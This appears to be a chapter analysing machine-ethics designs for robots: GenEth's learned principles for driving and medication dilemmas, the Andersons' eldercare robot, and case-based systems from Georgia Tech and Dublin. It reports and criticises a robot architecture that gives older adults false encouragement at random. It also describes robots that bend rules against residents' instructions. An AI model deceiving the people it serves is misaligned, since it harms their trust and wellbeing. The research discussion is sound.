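In *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014), an ethicist supplies the duties and their scales while entering cases, whereas MedEthEx started with a fixed list of duties and a fixed scale for each. GenEth represents each feature of an action by an integer for how far it is present or absent. Each feature has a corresponding duty to minimise or maximise it, and another integer records how far the action satisfies or violates that duty. Actions and cases are tuples of duty values, as in MedEthEx, and a principle is a test, p(a₁, a₂), that is true if action a₁ is ethically preferable to a₂.

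The principle is an "or" of clauses, and each clause is an "and" of lower bounds. If Δd₁ is the difference between the two actions on the first duty, Δd₂ the difference on the second, and so on, the principle has the form

p(a₁, a₂) is true if (Δd₁ ≥ v₁,₁ and … and Δdₙ ≥ vₙ,₁) or … or (Δd₁ ≥ v₁,ₘ and … and Δdₙ ≥ vₙ,ₘ).

To find the bounds, GenEth uses inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that looks for logical rules to fit positive and negative examples. A principle covers a case if the principle is true of it. The program must find a principle that covers every positive case and no negative one, which it does as follows:

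1. Set every bound to its lowest possible value, so that a single clause covers everything.
2. Raise the bounds step by step until the clause covers no negative case.
3. If this leaves some positive cases uncovered, start a new clause with the lowest bounds and raise them until it covers at least one of those cases and no negative case.
4. Repeat until the clauses together cover every positive case.

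Anderson and Anderson demonstrate this with assisted driving, where the question is whether an automatic system should take control from the driver. The example has little to do with social robots, but they publish the numbers for each step. The first three duties, in order, are to prevent collisions, stay in lane and respect the driver's autonomy.

In Case 1, there is an object ahead and the driver moves into a clear lane. Taking control scores (1, −1, −1) and leaving the driver alone scores (1, −1, 1). The ethicist chooses to leave the driver alone, so subtracting the first set of scores from the second gives the positive case, (0, 0, 2). The negative case is the reverse, (0, 0, −2). Each duty is scored from −1 to 1, so the differences can range from −2 to 2. GenEth begins with the lower bounds (−2, −2, −2), which cover both cases. Raising the bound for autonomy to −1 excludes the negative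 case and keeps the positive one, so the program stops at (−2, −2, −1). At this point the principle depends only on the driver's autonomy.

In Case 2, the driver is drifting in and out of the lane with nothing ahead. Taking control now scores (1, 1, −1), leaving the driver alone scores (1, −1, 1), and the verdict is to take control. The positive case is (0, 2, −2) and the negative case is (0, −2, 2). GenEth goes back to the lowest bounds. To exclude both negative cases, it raises the bounds for lane and autonomy to −1, but the resulting clause no longer covers Case 2. It therefore adds another clause and raises that clause's bound for staying in lane to 1, because at −1 or 0 the clause would still cover the reversal of Case 1, in which the lane makes no difference.

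| | Difference | Lane ≥ −1 and autonomy ≥ −1 | Lane ≥ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | (0, 0, 2) | covered | not covered |
| Case 2 | (0, 2, −2) | not covered | covered |
| Case 1 reversed | (0, 0, −2) | not covered | not covered |
| Case 2 reversed | (0, −2, 2) | not covered | not covered |

The published principle after two cases is ((−2, −1, −1), (−2, 1, −2)), which matches the table. Case 3, in which a speeding driver is taking a passenger to hospital, adds duties to keep to the speed limit and to prevent imminent harm to people, but the existing clauses already give the right answer. Case 4, in which the driver brakes for a bale of hay with another vehicle close behind, requires a third clause and wider scales for collisions and harm.

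Anderson and Anderson chose this method partly because examples are scarce when each one needs the agreement of ethicists. They also wanted a readable principle. A designer can trace a clause back to the case that produced it and cite that case as the reason for the robot's action. They considered support vector machines, a statistical method, but found its models almost impossible to explain. A decision tree built from the same driving cases gave a rule that was harder to read and covered fewer new examples.

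### When two verdicts contradict each other

GenEth compares each new verdict with the earlier ones. If two cases have identical duty values but the ethicist judges the same action right in one and wrong in the other, the verdicts contradict each other. The ethicist then has to change a verdict, name a feature that distinguishes the cases, or widen the scale of an existing feature.

Anderson and Anderson show this in *GENETH* with the case of a patient who refuses medicine. The robot can choose whether to notify an overseer, a person responsible for the patient.

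| Situation and verdict | Problem | Ethicist's response |
|---|---|---|
| The patient will come to harm without the medicine: notify | None | Adds harm as a feature |
| The medicine would only make the patient a little more comfortable: do not notify | Benefit, the only feature entered, counts against the verdict | Adds respect for autonomy |
| The medicine would remove debilitating symptoms: notify | Same values as the small-comfort case, opposite verdict | Widens the scale for benefit to run from −2 to 2 |
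| The benefit is small, but the patient does not respond at all: notify | Same values as the small-comfort case, opposite verdict | Adds interaction as a feature |

The small-comfort case also shows why a person needs to check GenEth's inferences. The preferable action, saying nothing, lacked the feature "benefit", so the program inferred a duty to minimise benefit. The user rejected this, and the program changed the duty to maximising benefit.

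The finished principle makes notifying preferable if it does better by at least 1 on avoiding harm or on interaction, or by at least 3 on benefit. A fourth clause covers the small-comfort case, in which silence is better. Before the team added the last case, the principle gave answers equivalent to MedEthEx's. Anderson and Anderson present this as a first validation, because GenEth reached the same result without being given the duties or their scales. But the ethicist who supplied harm, benefit and autonomy when prompted was working on a dilemma that the same project had already analysed in those terms, so the team already knew the answer it was looking for.

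Checking for contradictions is still valuable because a person who answers dozens of questions about care will probably be inconsistent somewhere. An online questionnaire would record the conflicting answers without flagging them, whereas GenEth requires the ethicist to explain why a silent patient differs from one who says no. However, almost any two situations differ in some way, and the software cannot distinguish a moral difference from one the ethicist invents to keep both verdicts. If an ethicist wanted the robot to report poor patients more readily than rich ones, adding wealth as a feature would remove the contradiction.

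### Testing the driving principle on new cases

After two more cases, about a driver far over the speed limit and a driver heading for a pedestrian, GenEth produced a principle with five clauses. The first action is preferable if, compared with the second, it does

1. better at staying in lane by at least 1; or
2. better at preventing collisions by at least 1; or
3. better at preventing imminent harm by at least 1; or
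4. better at keeping to the speed limit by at least 1, and worse at preventing harm by no more than 1; or
5. worse by no more than 1 on each of four duties: staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing harm.

The principle gives the correct verdict in all six training cases. The text of the 2014 paper attributes Case 1 to clause 4 and Case 5, the speeding driver, to clause 5, but the numbers fit only if the two clauses are swapped. Case 1 involves no difference in speed, so clause 4 cannot cover it.

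The principle may not settle a new case. Suppose a car can hold its lane exactly (action A) or drift slightly over the line to spare a pedestrian (action B). A keeps the lane better by 1, and B prevents imminent harm better by 4, the largest difference the scale allows. In the order collision, lane, autonomy, speed, harm, the difference between A and B is (0, 1, 0, 0, −4). Clause 1 puts no limit on harm, so A is preferable to B under it. The reverse difference is (0, −1, 0, 0, 4), so B is preferable to A under clause 3. Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018) say in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* that neither action is ethically preferable in such a situation. The car would therefore have no ethical reason to spare the pedestrian.

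No ethicist gave that verdict. None of the six cases requires a choice between staying in the lane and protecting a person, so nothing in them required GenEth to raise the bound on harm in clause 1. The program generalises as far as its examples allow, and six cases constrain it little, since the five scales allow 18,225 possible combinations of differences.

An action that is worse than another by 1 on all five duties still satisfies clause 5, because the clause puts no limit on collisions. Under the principle, the worse action is therefore preferable to the better one, and the better one is also preferable to the worse. GenEth checks the verdicts an ethicist enters for this kind of implausibility, but it does not check what the finished principle implies.

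A robot that has more than two options also needs to be able to sort them. Anderson and Anderson describe the relation that a principle defines as transitive: if P is at least as good as Q, and Q at least as good as R, then P is at least as good as R. The driving principle does not meet this condition. Take three actions that differ only in two duties:

| Action | Staying in lane | Preventing harm |
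|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | −1 |
| Q | 0 | 1 |
| R | 1 | 1 |

P is preferable to Q under clause 1, and Q is preferable to R under clause 5. But P is not preferable to R, because they keep the lane equally well and R is safer. A sorting routine that compares neighbours, and leaves a pair alone whenever the first action is preferable to the second, would leave the list as P, Q, R. The car would then do P, although R is better. If the list started in a different order, the car might do something else.

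Anderson and Anderson acknowledge part of the problem. In the medication paper, they show that a principle learned from one clear verdict also covers ties, and that adding ties as negative cases raises the bound and removes the error. For this reason they call all verdicts on untested cases provisional. An ethicist who saw the pedestrian example could quickly correct clause 1. It is harder to find such examples before the machine encounters them, although GenEth helps a little by suggesting what kind of case to enter next.

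A weighted sum would avoid ties of this kind and always give a transitive order. The six driving verdicts, unlike the four in MedEthEx, fit a set of simple weights: 1 for preventing collisions, 2 for staying in lane, 1 for autonomy, 1 for the speed limit and 2 for preventing harm. With these weights, the car spares the pedestrian by 8 points to 2. But the same verdicts also fit a weight of 10 for staying in lane, which would keep the car in its lane. Choosing between these weights would still require a judgement that nobody has made.

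### From a principle to a robot

The Andersons first put an ethical principle into a small humanoid robot called Nao, at what they describe as prototype level. In *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, they say they believe Nao was the first robot to choose its actions by an ethical principle. They later developed a fuller version with the roboticist Vincent Berenz of the Max Planck Institute. In *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (2018), the three report running it both in simulation and on a real robot.

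In this design, the robot uses the principle to choose its next action from everything it could do, including recharging, and ordinary software then carries out that action. An ethical governor that only vetoes bad actions has a smaller role. Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, defend this design by arguing that ethics also requires helping people, which a robot that only avoids forbidden actions might never do.

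The later robot has six actions:

- charge its battery
- remind the patient to take a medicine, and bring it
- engage a patient who has not moved for some time
- warn the patient that it will notify an overseer
- notify the overseer, if the patient has not responded well to a warning
- seek a task, by going back to a waiting position

Seven duties apply to them: honouring commitments, staying ready for work, minimising harm to the patient, maximising good to the patient, minimising non-interaction, respecting autonomy and preventing persistent immobility.

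The robot knows its situation through ten perceptions, each either true or false. They record whether the battery is low or fully charged, whether a medicine is due, whether the robot has reminded, engaged or warned the patient, whether the patient has refused the medicine or ignored a warning, and whether there has been prolonged immobility or no interaction. A decision tree (a chain of yes-or-no questions) uses these perceptions to fill in a table that gives each action a value for every duty, and the table is updated when a perception changes. The principle, which has ten clauses in this version, sorts the actions in the table, and the robot performs the one at the top.

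Two published tables show this happening. One, from the slides of Anderson, Anderson and Berenz in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, fits a moment when a reminder is due. The other, from Liao and colleagues, describes a fully charged robot whose patient has just refused. The values below omit two duties that are zero throughout, leaving commitments, readiness, avoiding harm, doing good and autonomy.

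| Action | Reminder due | Patient has refused |
|---|---|---|
| Charge | (−1, 1, 0, −1, 0) | (0, 1, −1, −1, 0) |
| Remind | (1, −1, 0, −1, 0) | (−1, −1, −1, −1, 0) |
| Engage | (−1, −1, 0, −1, 0) | (0, −1, −1, −1, 0) |
| Warn | (−1, 0, 0, −1, −1) | (0, 0, 1, −1, −1) |
| Notify | (−1, 0, 0, −1, −2) | (0, 0, 1, −1, −2) |
| Seek task | (−1, −1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, −1, −1, 1, 0) |

When the reminder is due, reminding ranks first because it is the only action that honours the robot's commitments. After the refusal, reminding ranks last and warning ranks first. Warning ranks above notifying because the two differ only in autonomy, which notifying violates more. It ranks above seeking a task because, under one clause, an action that does less good can still rank higher if it is better at avoiding harm by at least 1 and worse at doing good by no more than 2.

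Liao and colleagues also built a method for explaining such choices, because the robot could not explain its actions before. The method treats each action as an argument that other actions can defeat. The explanation for not charging is that warning satisfies the duty to avoid harm, which outweighs charging's advantage in readiness even though warning intrudes on autonomy. The two actions do equally badly on the duty to do good, so the explanation omits that duty. A nurse could follow this explanation and disagree with it, which is an advantage over a system that gives no reasons. But the method does not trace a clause back to the ethicist's cases, which Liao and colleagues leave for later work, or explain the numbers in the table.

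### Who sets the duty values

Those numbers affect the robot's choice as much as the principle does. Suppose the medicine is a mild painkiller and an ethicist decides that missing it does no harm. If we change every harm value in the right-hand column to zero and keep the principle the same, "seek task" moves to the top. The robot then leaves the patient alone instead of threatening to report the refusal.

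In the later robot, the values come from the project's ethicist, who supplied example situations with completed tables, from which a learning program built the decision tree. Each table has 42 entries. Ten yes-or-no perceptions allow 1,024 combinations, although many, such as those in which the battery is both low and full, should never occur. The ethicist's judgement therefore affects both the verdicts behind the principle and the values to which the principle applies. The verdicts are supposed to reflect agreement among ethicists, with disputed questions left out. Liao and colleagues describe no such agreement about the values, some of which are debatable. For instance, going back to wait for a task scores 1 for doing good to the patient, while bringing the patient a medicine that is due scores −1.

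The robot, as Liao and colleagues describe it, also has no perception for how serious a missed dose would be. A refused heart tablet and a refused painkiller produce the same table, and so the same warning. The dilemma of the refused medicine depends on that difference in seriousness, which GenEth's principle for notifying an overseer takes into account.

The earlier Nao prototype was better in this respect. An overseer entered when the medicine was due, the greatest harm that missing it could cause (none, some or considerable), and how many hours that harm would take to develop. The overseer entered similar figures for the expected benefit. The robot then adjusted the duty values as the hours passed, so it could let a refusal stand at first and act on it later. This division of labour is sensible because doctors and nurses, unlike ethicists, know how quickly a missed dose becomes dangerous.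 Somebody still has to decide what "considerable" means and when a rising risk outweighs the patient's wish.

Probability makes this harder. Anderson and Anderson keep the principle simpler by leaving time and probability to the part of the system that calculates the values. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a stroke and a certainty of mild discomfort must then each be converted to a whole number between −2 and 2. Whoever writes that conversion makes an ethical decision that does not appear in any clause of the principle.

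### When the robot misperceives

The robot's original decision procedure treats every perception as a fact, so it cannot detect the conflict if the sensors report that the battery is both low and fully charged. Liao and colleagues add a layer of reasoning to resolve such conflicts. In their example, the robot also perceives that the battery is behaving abnormally. One rule is that a low battery is not fully charged. Another is that a fully charged battery is not low, but only if the battery is normal. Because the battery is abnormal, only the first rule applies, so the robot concludes that the battery is low, discards the report of a full charge and draws up a new table.

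As printed, that new table contains another tie, because charging and seeking a task are each preferable to the other under different clauses. If this comparison was among the training cases, GenEth's method should have ruled out one of the two results, so the bounds may contain a misprint. The tie doesn't affect the robot in the example, because the patient has also refused a medicine and warning still comes first.

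The added layer handles perceptions that contradict each other under a hand-written rule. Many mistakes in a care home would not produce such a contradiction. A robot might mishear "I've just taken it" as a refusal, or record a joke as one, and none of its other perceptions would conflict with that. Because each perception is either true or false, the robot also cannot record that it is only 60% sure of what it heard and ask the patient to repeat it. It would fill in the table for a refusal, sort the actions correctly by the ethicists' principle, and warn a patient who had already taken the tablet that it would report them.

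## Deciding by comparison with stored expert cases

GenEth generalises a principle from ethicists' verdicts, and that principle can have consequences that no ethicist endorsed. A robot can instead store the verdicts without deriving a principle. When it meets a new situation, it looks for the most similar one that an expert has judged and follows that verdict. This method, called case-based reasoning, resembles how lawyers argue from precedent.

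*Transferable Expertise for Autonomous Agents via Real-World Case-Based Learning* (2026) lists its four usual steps. For a resident who refuses a blood-pressure tablet, they might go like this:

1. Retrieve similar cases, such as another resident's refusal of a heart tablet.
2. Reuse the verdict, for example to remind the resident once more and then tell a nurse.
3. Revise it to fit the new situation, perhaps by telling the doctor because no nurse is on duty.
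4. Retain the new case for later use.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) traces the theory behind this approach to common law, and especially to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's arguments for reasoning by analogy. The robot doesn't need a general principle, but it does need a measure of similarity, and it has little guidance when no stored case is similar. Two research groups have designed social robots that use cases, one to choose the action directly and the other to find exceptions to written rules.

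### The Georgia Tech architecture

The Georgia Tech and Penn State team turned its 2020 surveys on deception into cases for a Nao robot. In the design that Chen and colleagues describe, the robot watches an older adult practise sorting pills. It can then give either an accurate assessment or false encouragement. It chooses as follows:

1. Before the session, somebody selects a framework, which is either folk morality or one of the five ethical theories in the survey.
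2. The robot classifies the learner's performance as acceptable or poor, and the learner's mood as calm or frustrated.
3. The program retrieves the case in the selected framework that best matches these two facts.
4. The case contains a probability for deceiving and one for telling the truth, both derived from the survey answers. The program picks one of the two actions at random, using these probabilities.
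5. A second random draw, with probabilities set by the researchers, picks a gesture, so that the robot does not keep repeating itself.

The fourth step chooses an action at random, weighted by the share of respondents who approved of it. If 40% approved of deceiving a calm learner who is doing well, the robot deceives in 40% of such situations. Over ten mistakes by the same learner, it gives about four false encouragements, with a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.6¹⁰) of at least one. A majority against deception therefore makes the robot deceive less often, but gives a learner who makes repeated mistakes little protection from being deceived.

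The random draw also does worse than a simple majority rule by the respondents' own standards. Suppose the 60% who reject deception all approve of telling the truth. If the robot always tells the truth, 60% of respondents approve of its choice every time. If it draws at random, 40% approve when it deceives and 60% when it doesn't, which averages 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6, or 52%. The gap is widest, at 12.5 percentage points, when opinion splits 75 to 25. A robot that draws at random can also deceive people even when a very large majority rejects deception. In the team's 2023 survey about a robot, only 14% of answers accepted deceiving the pill sorter, but a robot drawing at random from those answers would still give false encouragement about one time in seven.

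The percentages mean something different for the five theories, because the ethicists were judging what each theory recommends. A figure of 40% under utilitarianism reflects disagreement about what utilitarianism implies. A utilitarian who was unsure which action would turn out better would choose the one with the better expected outcome rather than choosing at random.

The team offers an argument that could support the draw. According to *A Robot Ethics Dilemma*, when people cannot agree on the right action, a robot could arguably do something that at least some of them would find reasonable. The team adds that this is easier to defend when little is at stake. The argument may be good enough for deliberately losing a board game to a child, but it is weaker for pill sorting, which is the high-risk task in the team's surveys.

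The architecture can measure similarity by Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two lists of numbers. But two yes-or-no features allow only four situations, so if the case base covers all four, the best match is always exact and retrieval is just a lookup in a four-row table. Chen and colleagues say that adding more descriptive features would be easy, provided the case base is updated too. That update could take a lot of work, because each additional yes-or-no feature doubles the number of situations. Five features would give 32 situations for each of the six frameworks, or 192 in all, and the team had 22 usable responses from experts.

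Chen and colleagues also expect the robot to add cases as it interacts with people. But someone has to judge each new case, because if the robot just stored what it did, its lottery results would become precedents.

Choosing a framework is also difficult because there is no agreement on a correct moral theory. The team started from this disagreement, and its design leaves the matter to whoever selects the framework before the session. Chen and colleagues propose adding moral emotions such as guilt and empathy to the architecture. The system remains in the laboratory. In 2022 they were still implementing the basic version and planning tests on physical robots, and in 2023 Arkin, Borenstein and colleagues announced, in *Robots, Case-based Reasoning, and ChatGPT*, a presentation of scenarios that used the software and robots they had developed.

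### Bending a rule to help someone

Rajitha Ramanayake and Vivek Nallur of University College Dublin give stored cases a smaller role. Their robot normally follows written rules and uses the cases to help it recognise exceptions. They call these exceptions pro-social rule bending, after E. W. Morrison's research on employees who deliberately break a rule for someone else's benefit. For example, a nurse might let a visitor stay past visiting hours because a patient is frightened.

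In *Implementing Pro-social Rule Bending in an Elder-care Robot Environment*, Ramanayake and Nallur first tried this on the monitoring robot that a resident tells to stay out of the bathroom. They simulated a small home as a 13-by-13 grid, with a resident whose bathroom visits last ten minutes on average (standard deviation five minutes), and compared three robots. The first only follows rules, including a rule against entering a room after being told not to. The second, a utilitarian robot, adds up scores for the resident's autonomy, the resident's wellbeing and its own availability, which depends on its battery. The third has the same rules as the first but can bend them, and is set to prioritise wellbeing far above autonomy.

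| Situation | Rules only | Utilitarian | Rule-bending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ten-minute visit | Stays out | Stays out | Stays out |
| Resident never comes out | Stays out | Goes in at step 271 | Goes in at step 43 |
| Twenty-minute visit, nothing wrong | Stays out | Stays out | Goes in at step 43 |
| Ten-minute visit, history of emergencies | Stays out | Goes in at step 82 | Goes in at step 23 |

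Each step represents 30 seconds, so the rule-bending robot reaches the resident who never comes out almost two hours before the utilitarian robot does. In a fifth situation, with a nearly empty battery, the utilitarian robot leaves to recharge at once, while the rule-bending robot stays near the resident until step 26. But the rule-bending robot also walks in on a resident who is just taking a long time. Ramanayake and Nallur acknowledge that this violates the resident's autonomy for no gain. They attribute it mainly to the robot's inability to see through walls.

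The comparison favours the rule-bending robot because Ramanayake and Nallur deliberately gave the first robot incomplete rules, to reflect how hard it is to foresee everything. None of those rules limits how long a resident can be out of sight. The first robot would behave much like the rule-bending robot in the second and third situations if it had one more exception, "unless the visit has lasted more than 15 minutes". The simulation is therefore better evidence for allowing exceptions than for storing them as cases. The practical argument for cases is that a care worker can judge a described incident without drafting a rule. Ramanayake and Nallur also chose cases because a person can trace each decision to its sources and the method works when some information is missing.

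### Inside the medication robot

In Ramanayake and Nallur's *A Virtuous Care-Robot?*, the second version of the robot faces the dilemma of a resident refusing medicine. It has the usual three options: record the incident, remind the resident again or alert a care worker.

An ethical governor evaluates these actions at every step of the simulation:

1. It checks each action against two rules. The robot must obey the resident's instructions, and it must alert a care worker if the resident has acknowledged a reminder without taking the medicine.
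2. It scores each action for autonomy and wellbeing.
3. It asks the case base whether an expert would find the action acceptable, and which value the expert wanted to promote.
4. If the rules and the case base disagree, it checks whether the scores and the risk fall within limits set by the robot's "character".
5. It recommends the most acceptable action. If there are several, the robot gives priority to what the resident has told it to do.

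The autonomy scores are fixed. Obeying an instruction scores 1, recording an incident scores 0.5, and disobeying an instruction or alerting a care worker scores −0.7. Each follow-up reminder lowers the score by another 0.1, so the seventh is as bad for autonomy as alerting a care worker.

Wellbeing is less certain, so the governor represents it as a probability distribution over possible scores. The distribution shifts towards harm as the medicine becomes more important and the resident misses more doses. Whoever writes these formulas makes ethical choices that are not in any stored case, as does the ethicist who sets the duty values in the Andersons' robot. Ramanayake and Nallur created the formulas for the simulator and say that real robots will need more accurate ones.

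### How the nearest cases vote

Each stored case contains what the robot perceived, the calculated scores, a proposed action and an expert's verdict on that action. It also includes the expert's intention, such as protecting autonomy. Only one person, an experienced elder-care practitioner, validated the cases used in the bathroom robot simulation.

To judge a new situation, the program finds the three nearest cases and takes a weighted vote. Each case's weight is 1 divided by its distance, so closer cases count for more. Any case at a distance of 0.1 or less has a weight of 10, because without a cap an identical case would have infinite weight.

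Suppose the nearest case is at a distance of 0.05 and favours recording the incident. The other two, at 0.2 and 0.5, oppose it.

| Distance | Verdict on recording | Weight in the medication robot | Weight in the bathroom robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Acceptable | 10 | 5 |
| 0.2 | Unacceptable | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | Unacceptable | 2 | 2 |

In the medication robot, the near-identical case wins by 10 to 7 against two looser matches. The bathroom robot had a lower cap, giving a weight of 5 to every case at a distance of 0.2 or less, so the same case would lose by 5 to 7. The cap, a constant set by the programmer, therefore determines whether one closely matching precedent can override two looser ones, a question lawyers argue about at length.

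### What the character settings do

The case base can challenge a rule, but it cannot overturn one by itself. What happens depends on whether the rules and the expert opinion agree:

| Rules | Expert opinion from the cases | Governor's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Allow the action | Acceptable | Accept |
| Forbid it | Unacceptable | Reject |
| Forbid it | Acceptable | Accept only if all scores and the risk are within the character's limits |
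| Allow it | Unacceptable | Reject if the action does too much damage to the value the expert cared about, or if the risk is too high |

Whoever sets up the robot gives each value a setting, C, of up to 10. A higher setting makes it easier for the robot to break rules to promote that value, and limits how much the value can be harmed when a rule is broken for another one. An action that breaks a rule to promote a value must score at least (10 − C)/10 on that value. On any value that was not the expert's aim, it must score at least (C − 10)/10, using that value's own C. With autonomy set to 8, for example, the robot will break a rule to promote autonomy if the action scores at least 0.2 on autonomy. If the aim is wellbeing, the action must score at least −0.2 on autonomy. With autonomy set to 3, these limits are 0.7 and −0.7.

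Changing the autonomy setting by one point can change what the robot does. The bathroom robot had a setting of 3, and disobeying the resident scores −0.7. If it used these same formulas, it was only just permitted to go in. At a setting of 4, the limit would be −0.6, and the robot would wait outside however long the resident stayed.

A third setting, risk propensity, determines how much risk the robot may take:

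risk threshold = (exp(C/4.17) − 1)/10

This gives about 0.03 at C = 1, 0.23 at C = 5 and 1.0 at C = 10. Because the scale is uneven, a care home that chose 5 as a middle value would get less than a quarter of the maximum tolerance.

The governor compares this threshold with the largest product of a possible wellbeing score and its probability. Harms have negative scores, so in the formula as printed, the largest product would come from a benefit. The calculation makes sense only if it uses the size of the harm, which is presumably what Ramanayake and Nallur intended.

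For example, a resident might acknowledge a reminder to take a painkiller but not swallow it. If the robot only records this, it breaks the second rule. Suppose the stored cases support recording for the sake of autonomy. Recording scores 0.5 for autonomy, so the autonomy setting must be at least 5. For wellbeing, the published formulas give a most probable score of about −0.52 if the resident has not missed any doses before, and about −0.77 after two missed doses. With a wellbeing setting of 4, the limit is −0.6. If the risk is acceptable, the robot will therefore accept a first refusal but not one after two missed doses, even if the expert would accept both.

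### Six refusals and four characters

Ramanayake and Nallur tested the medication robot in six simulated cases. The medicine was a painkiller, a blood-pressure medicine or insulin, and the resident had previously missed either no doses or two. The simulated resident keeps postponing and acknowledging reminders but never takes the medicine. The four robots differed only in character:

- cautious autonomy: high concern for autonomy, very low tolerance of risk
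- bold autonomy: high concern for autonomy, high tolerance of risk
- moderate: a slight preference for autonomy, some concern for wellbeing, moderate tolerance of risk
- bold wellbeing: high concern for wellbeing, high tolerance of risk

In the table, a failure means that the resident acknowledged a reminder but did not take the medicine. The expert's advice comes from the case base.

| Medicine and doses already missed | Expert's advice | Cautious autonomy | Bold autonomy | Moderate | Bold wellbeing |
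|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painkiller, none | Record after 2nd failure | Keeps reminding | Records after 3rd | Records after 3rd | Alerts after 2nd |
| Blood pressure, none | Alert after 2nd | Alerts after 3rd | Alerts after 3rd | Alerts after 3rd | Alerts after 1st |
| Insulin, none | Alert after 1st | Alerts after 1st | Alerts after 1st | Alerts after 1st | Alerts after 1st |
| Painkiller, two | Record after 2nd | Keeps reminding | Records after 2nd | Keeps reminding | Alerts after 1st |
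| Blood pressure, two | Alert after 1st | Alerts after 1st | Alerts after 1st | Alerts after 1st | Alerts after 1st |
| Insulin, two | Alert after 1st | Alerts after 1st | Alerts after 1st | Alerts after 1st | Alerts after 1st |

In the three cases where the expert wanted an immediate alert, all four robots gave one. The rules also require an alert in these cases, so the character settings don't affect the decision. This is a useful safeguard because even a robot with a strong preference for autonomy cannot ignore a missed dose of insulin.

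In the other three cases, which are harder, the robots rarely did what the expert advised. Only one of the 12 runs, the bold autonomy robot with the painkiller after two missed doses, matched both the expert's action and its timing. Some of this difference is intentional, since character is supposed to make the robots behave differently. But in the first two cases, no character reproduced the expert's advice, not even the moderate one. A care home that wanted its robot to do what its own practitioner recommends might not find a setting that works.

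The cautious autonomy robot also behaves oddly. When the resident refuses a painkiller, it keeps reminding them until the simulation ends, because merely recording the refusal would be a risk out of character for it. Ramanayake and Nallur concede that this is not ideal but call it predictable. A resident might doubt that this robot has a high regard for autonomy. Two ethicists who rated the four robots were still mostly positive.

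Ramanayake and Nallur admit that some combinations of behaviour are impossible under any setting. Their example is a robot that would alert someone immediately about the painkiller, but merely record a refusal of the blood-pressure medicine after several reminders. A setting strict enough for the painkiller is also strict for the more important medicine. Few care homes would want this combination, but it might make sense for a particular resident, for instance if unrelieved pain makes that person fall. They think a different way of representing character could solve the problem. They also describe the simulation as deliberately simplified and not intended for real-world use.

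### Which cases count as similar

Both designs depend on a measure of distance, and a poor measure can lead the robot to a bad decision even when the expert's advice is good. Suppose the case base contains only two of the six refusals above. For the painkiller with no missed doses, the expert says to record the refusal. For the blood-pressure medicine with two missed doses, the expert says to alert a care worker. The robot now meets a resident who refuses insulin for the first time. If we score the importance of the medicine from 1 to 3 and count the missed doses, the painkiller case is (1, 0), the blood-pressure case is (2, 2) and the insulin case is (3, 0).

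| Distance from the insulin refusal | Painkiller, none missed | Blood pressure, two missed | Verdict followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features count equally | 2 | √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.24 | Record |
| Importance counts double | 4 | √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.83 | Alert |

With equal weights, the robot treats the insulin like the painkiller and tells nobody. Both stored verdicts are sensible, and the mistake comes entirely from the measure of distance. Doubling the weight on importance corrects it, but someone has to make the ethical judgement that importance deserves more weight.

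*Learning similarity measures from data* (2020) notes that designers typically build such measures as weighted distances like this one, and that people who understand both the subject and the method are hard to find. It proposes learning the measure with a neural network instead, which would help greatly where labelled examples are plentiful. A project with one care practitioner or 22 ethicists does not have that many. Using a network would also give up some of the clarity that made cases attractive.

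In Ramanayake and Nallur's robots, each case includes the calculated scores. This is partly sensible because two situations with the same effect on wellbeing are probably morally alike. But it means the case base is not an independent check on the scores. If the formula underestimates the harm of a missed dose, the robot may retrieve the wrong precedents and then compare the same mistaken score with its limits.

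### When no stored case is close

The voting rule has no distance cut-off, so the program always uses the three nearest cases, however remote. Cases at distances of 2, 3 and 4 get weights of 0.5, 0.33 and 0.25, and one of the two verdicts still wins. The governor receives this answer in the same form as if the program had found an exact match. It would be safer for the robot to ask a person when the distances are large. The character settings provide some protection when a remote precedent would break a rule, but none when the precedent agrees with a bad rule.

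Ramanayake and Nallur later tested how well the robots handle situations missing from the case base. *A Virtuous Care-Robot?* compares the outcomes, order and timing of the robots' actions. Performance improved with more scenarios, and usually with more varied ones. The robots could apply what experts had said about one dilemma to another only to a limited extent, and some dilemmas were harder than others. Limited transfer is what one would expect, because a verdict about entering a bathroom has little in common with one about reporting a refused tablet unless the program has some representation of why each was right.

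One way to get more cases is to generate them. *Case Repositories* (2023) proposes a collection of precedents for AI systems in general, assembled with the help of domain experts, the public and language models. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, the process starts with a few seed cases, such as a question from an online legal advice forum about a mobile game company. Experts say which features of a case matter, and a language model writes variations, such as making the person older or younger if age matters.

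For a care robot, one case of a patient refusing a tablet could be turned into dozens by varying the medicine, the number of missed doses and the degree of dementia. This would fill gaps between known cases more easily than waiting for new ones to occur on a ward. However, someone still has to judge the variations, and they will only cover features that experts mention.

### Tracing and correcting a decision

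The medication robot logs which cases influenced a decision and how distant each was from the current situation. It also produces a short explanation in everyday language that a care worker can follow without technical training. When it bends a rule, it names the rule and states that experts consider the action desirable in this context and that the action greatly increases one value without reducing the others much. The explanation would be less misleading if it included the number of experts, since a reader might assume a panel was consulted.

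Arkin and colleagues see a similar advantage in their architecture, and contrast case-based systems with ChatGPT's potential lack of transparency. But a trace through their program ends with a percentage and a random draw. An older adult who asks why the robot praised a badly sorted box of pills would learn that some share of respondents had approved and that the draw had selected "deceive". That accurately explains what caused the praise, but it doesn't give a reason for deceiving anyone. Ramanayake and Nallur's cases come slightly closer to giving a reason because they record what the expert was trying to protect.

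Even a good trace may not persuade people. *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning* (2020) points out that users are unlikely to accept a similar case as an explanation if they cannot see why the program considers it similar. Giving a numerical distance doesn't help much, because few people know whether 0.2 is small. A nurse would more easily accept an explanation such as "another resident refused the same medicine after two missed doses".

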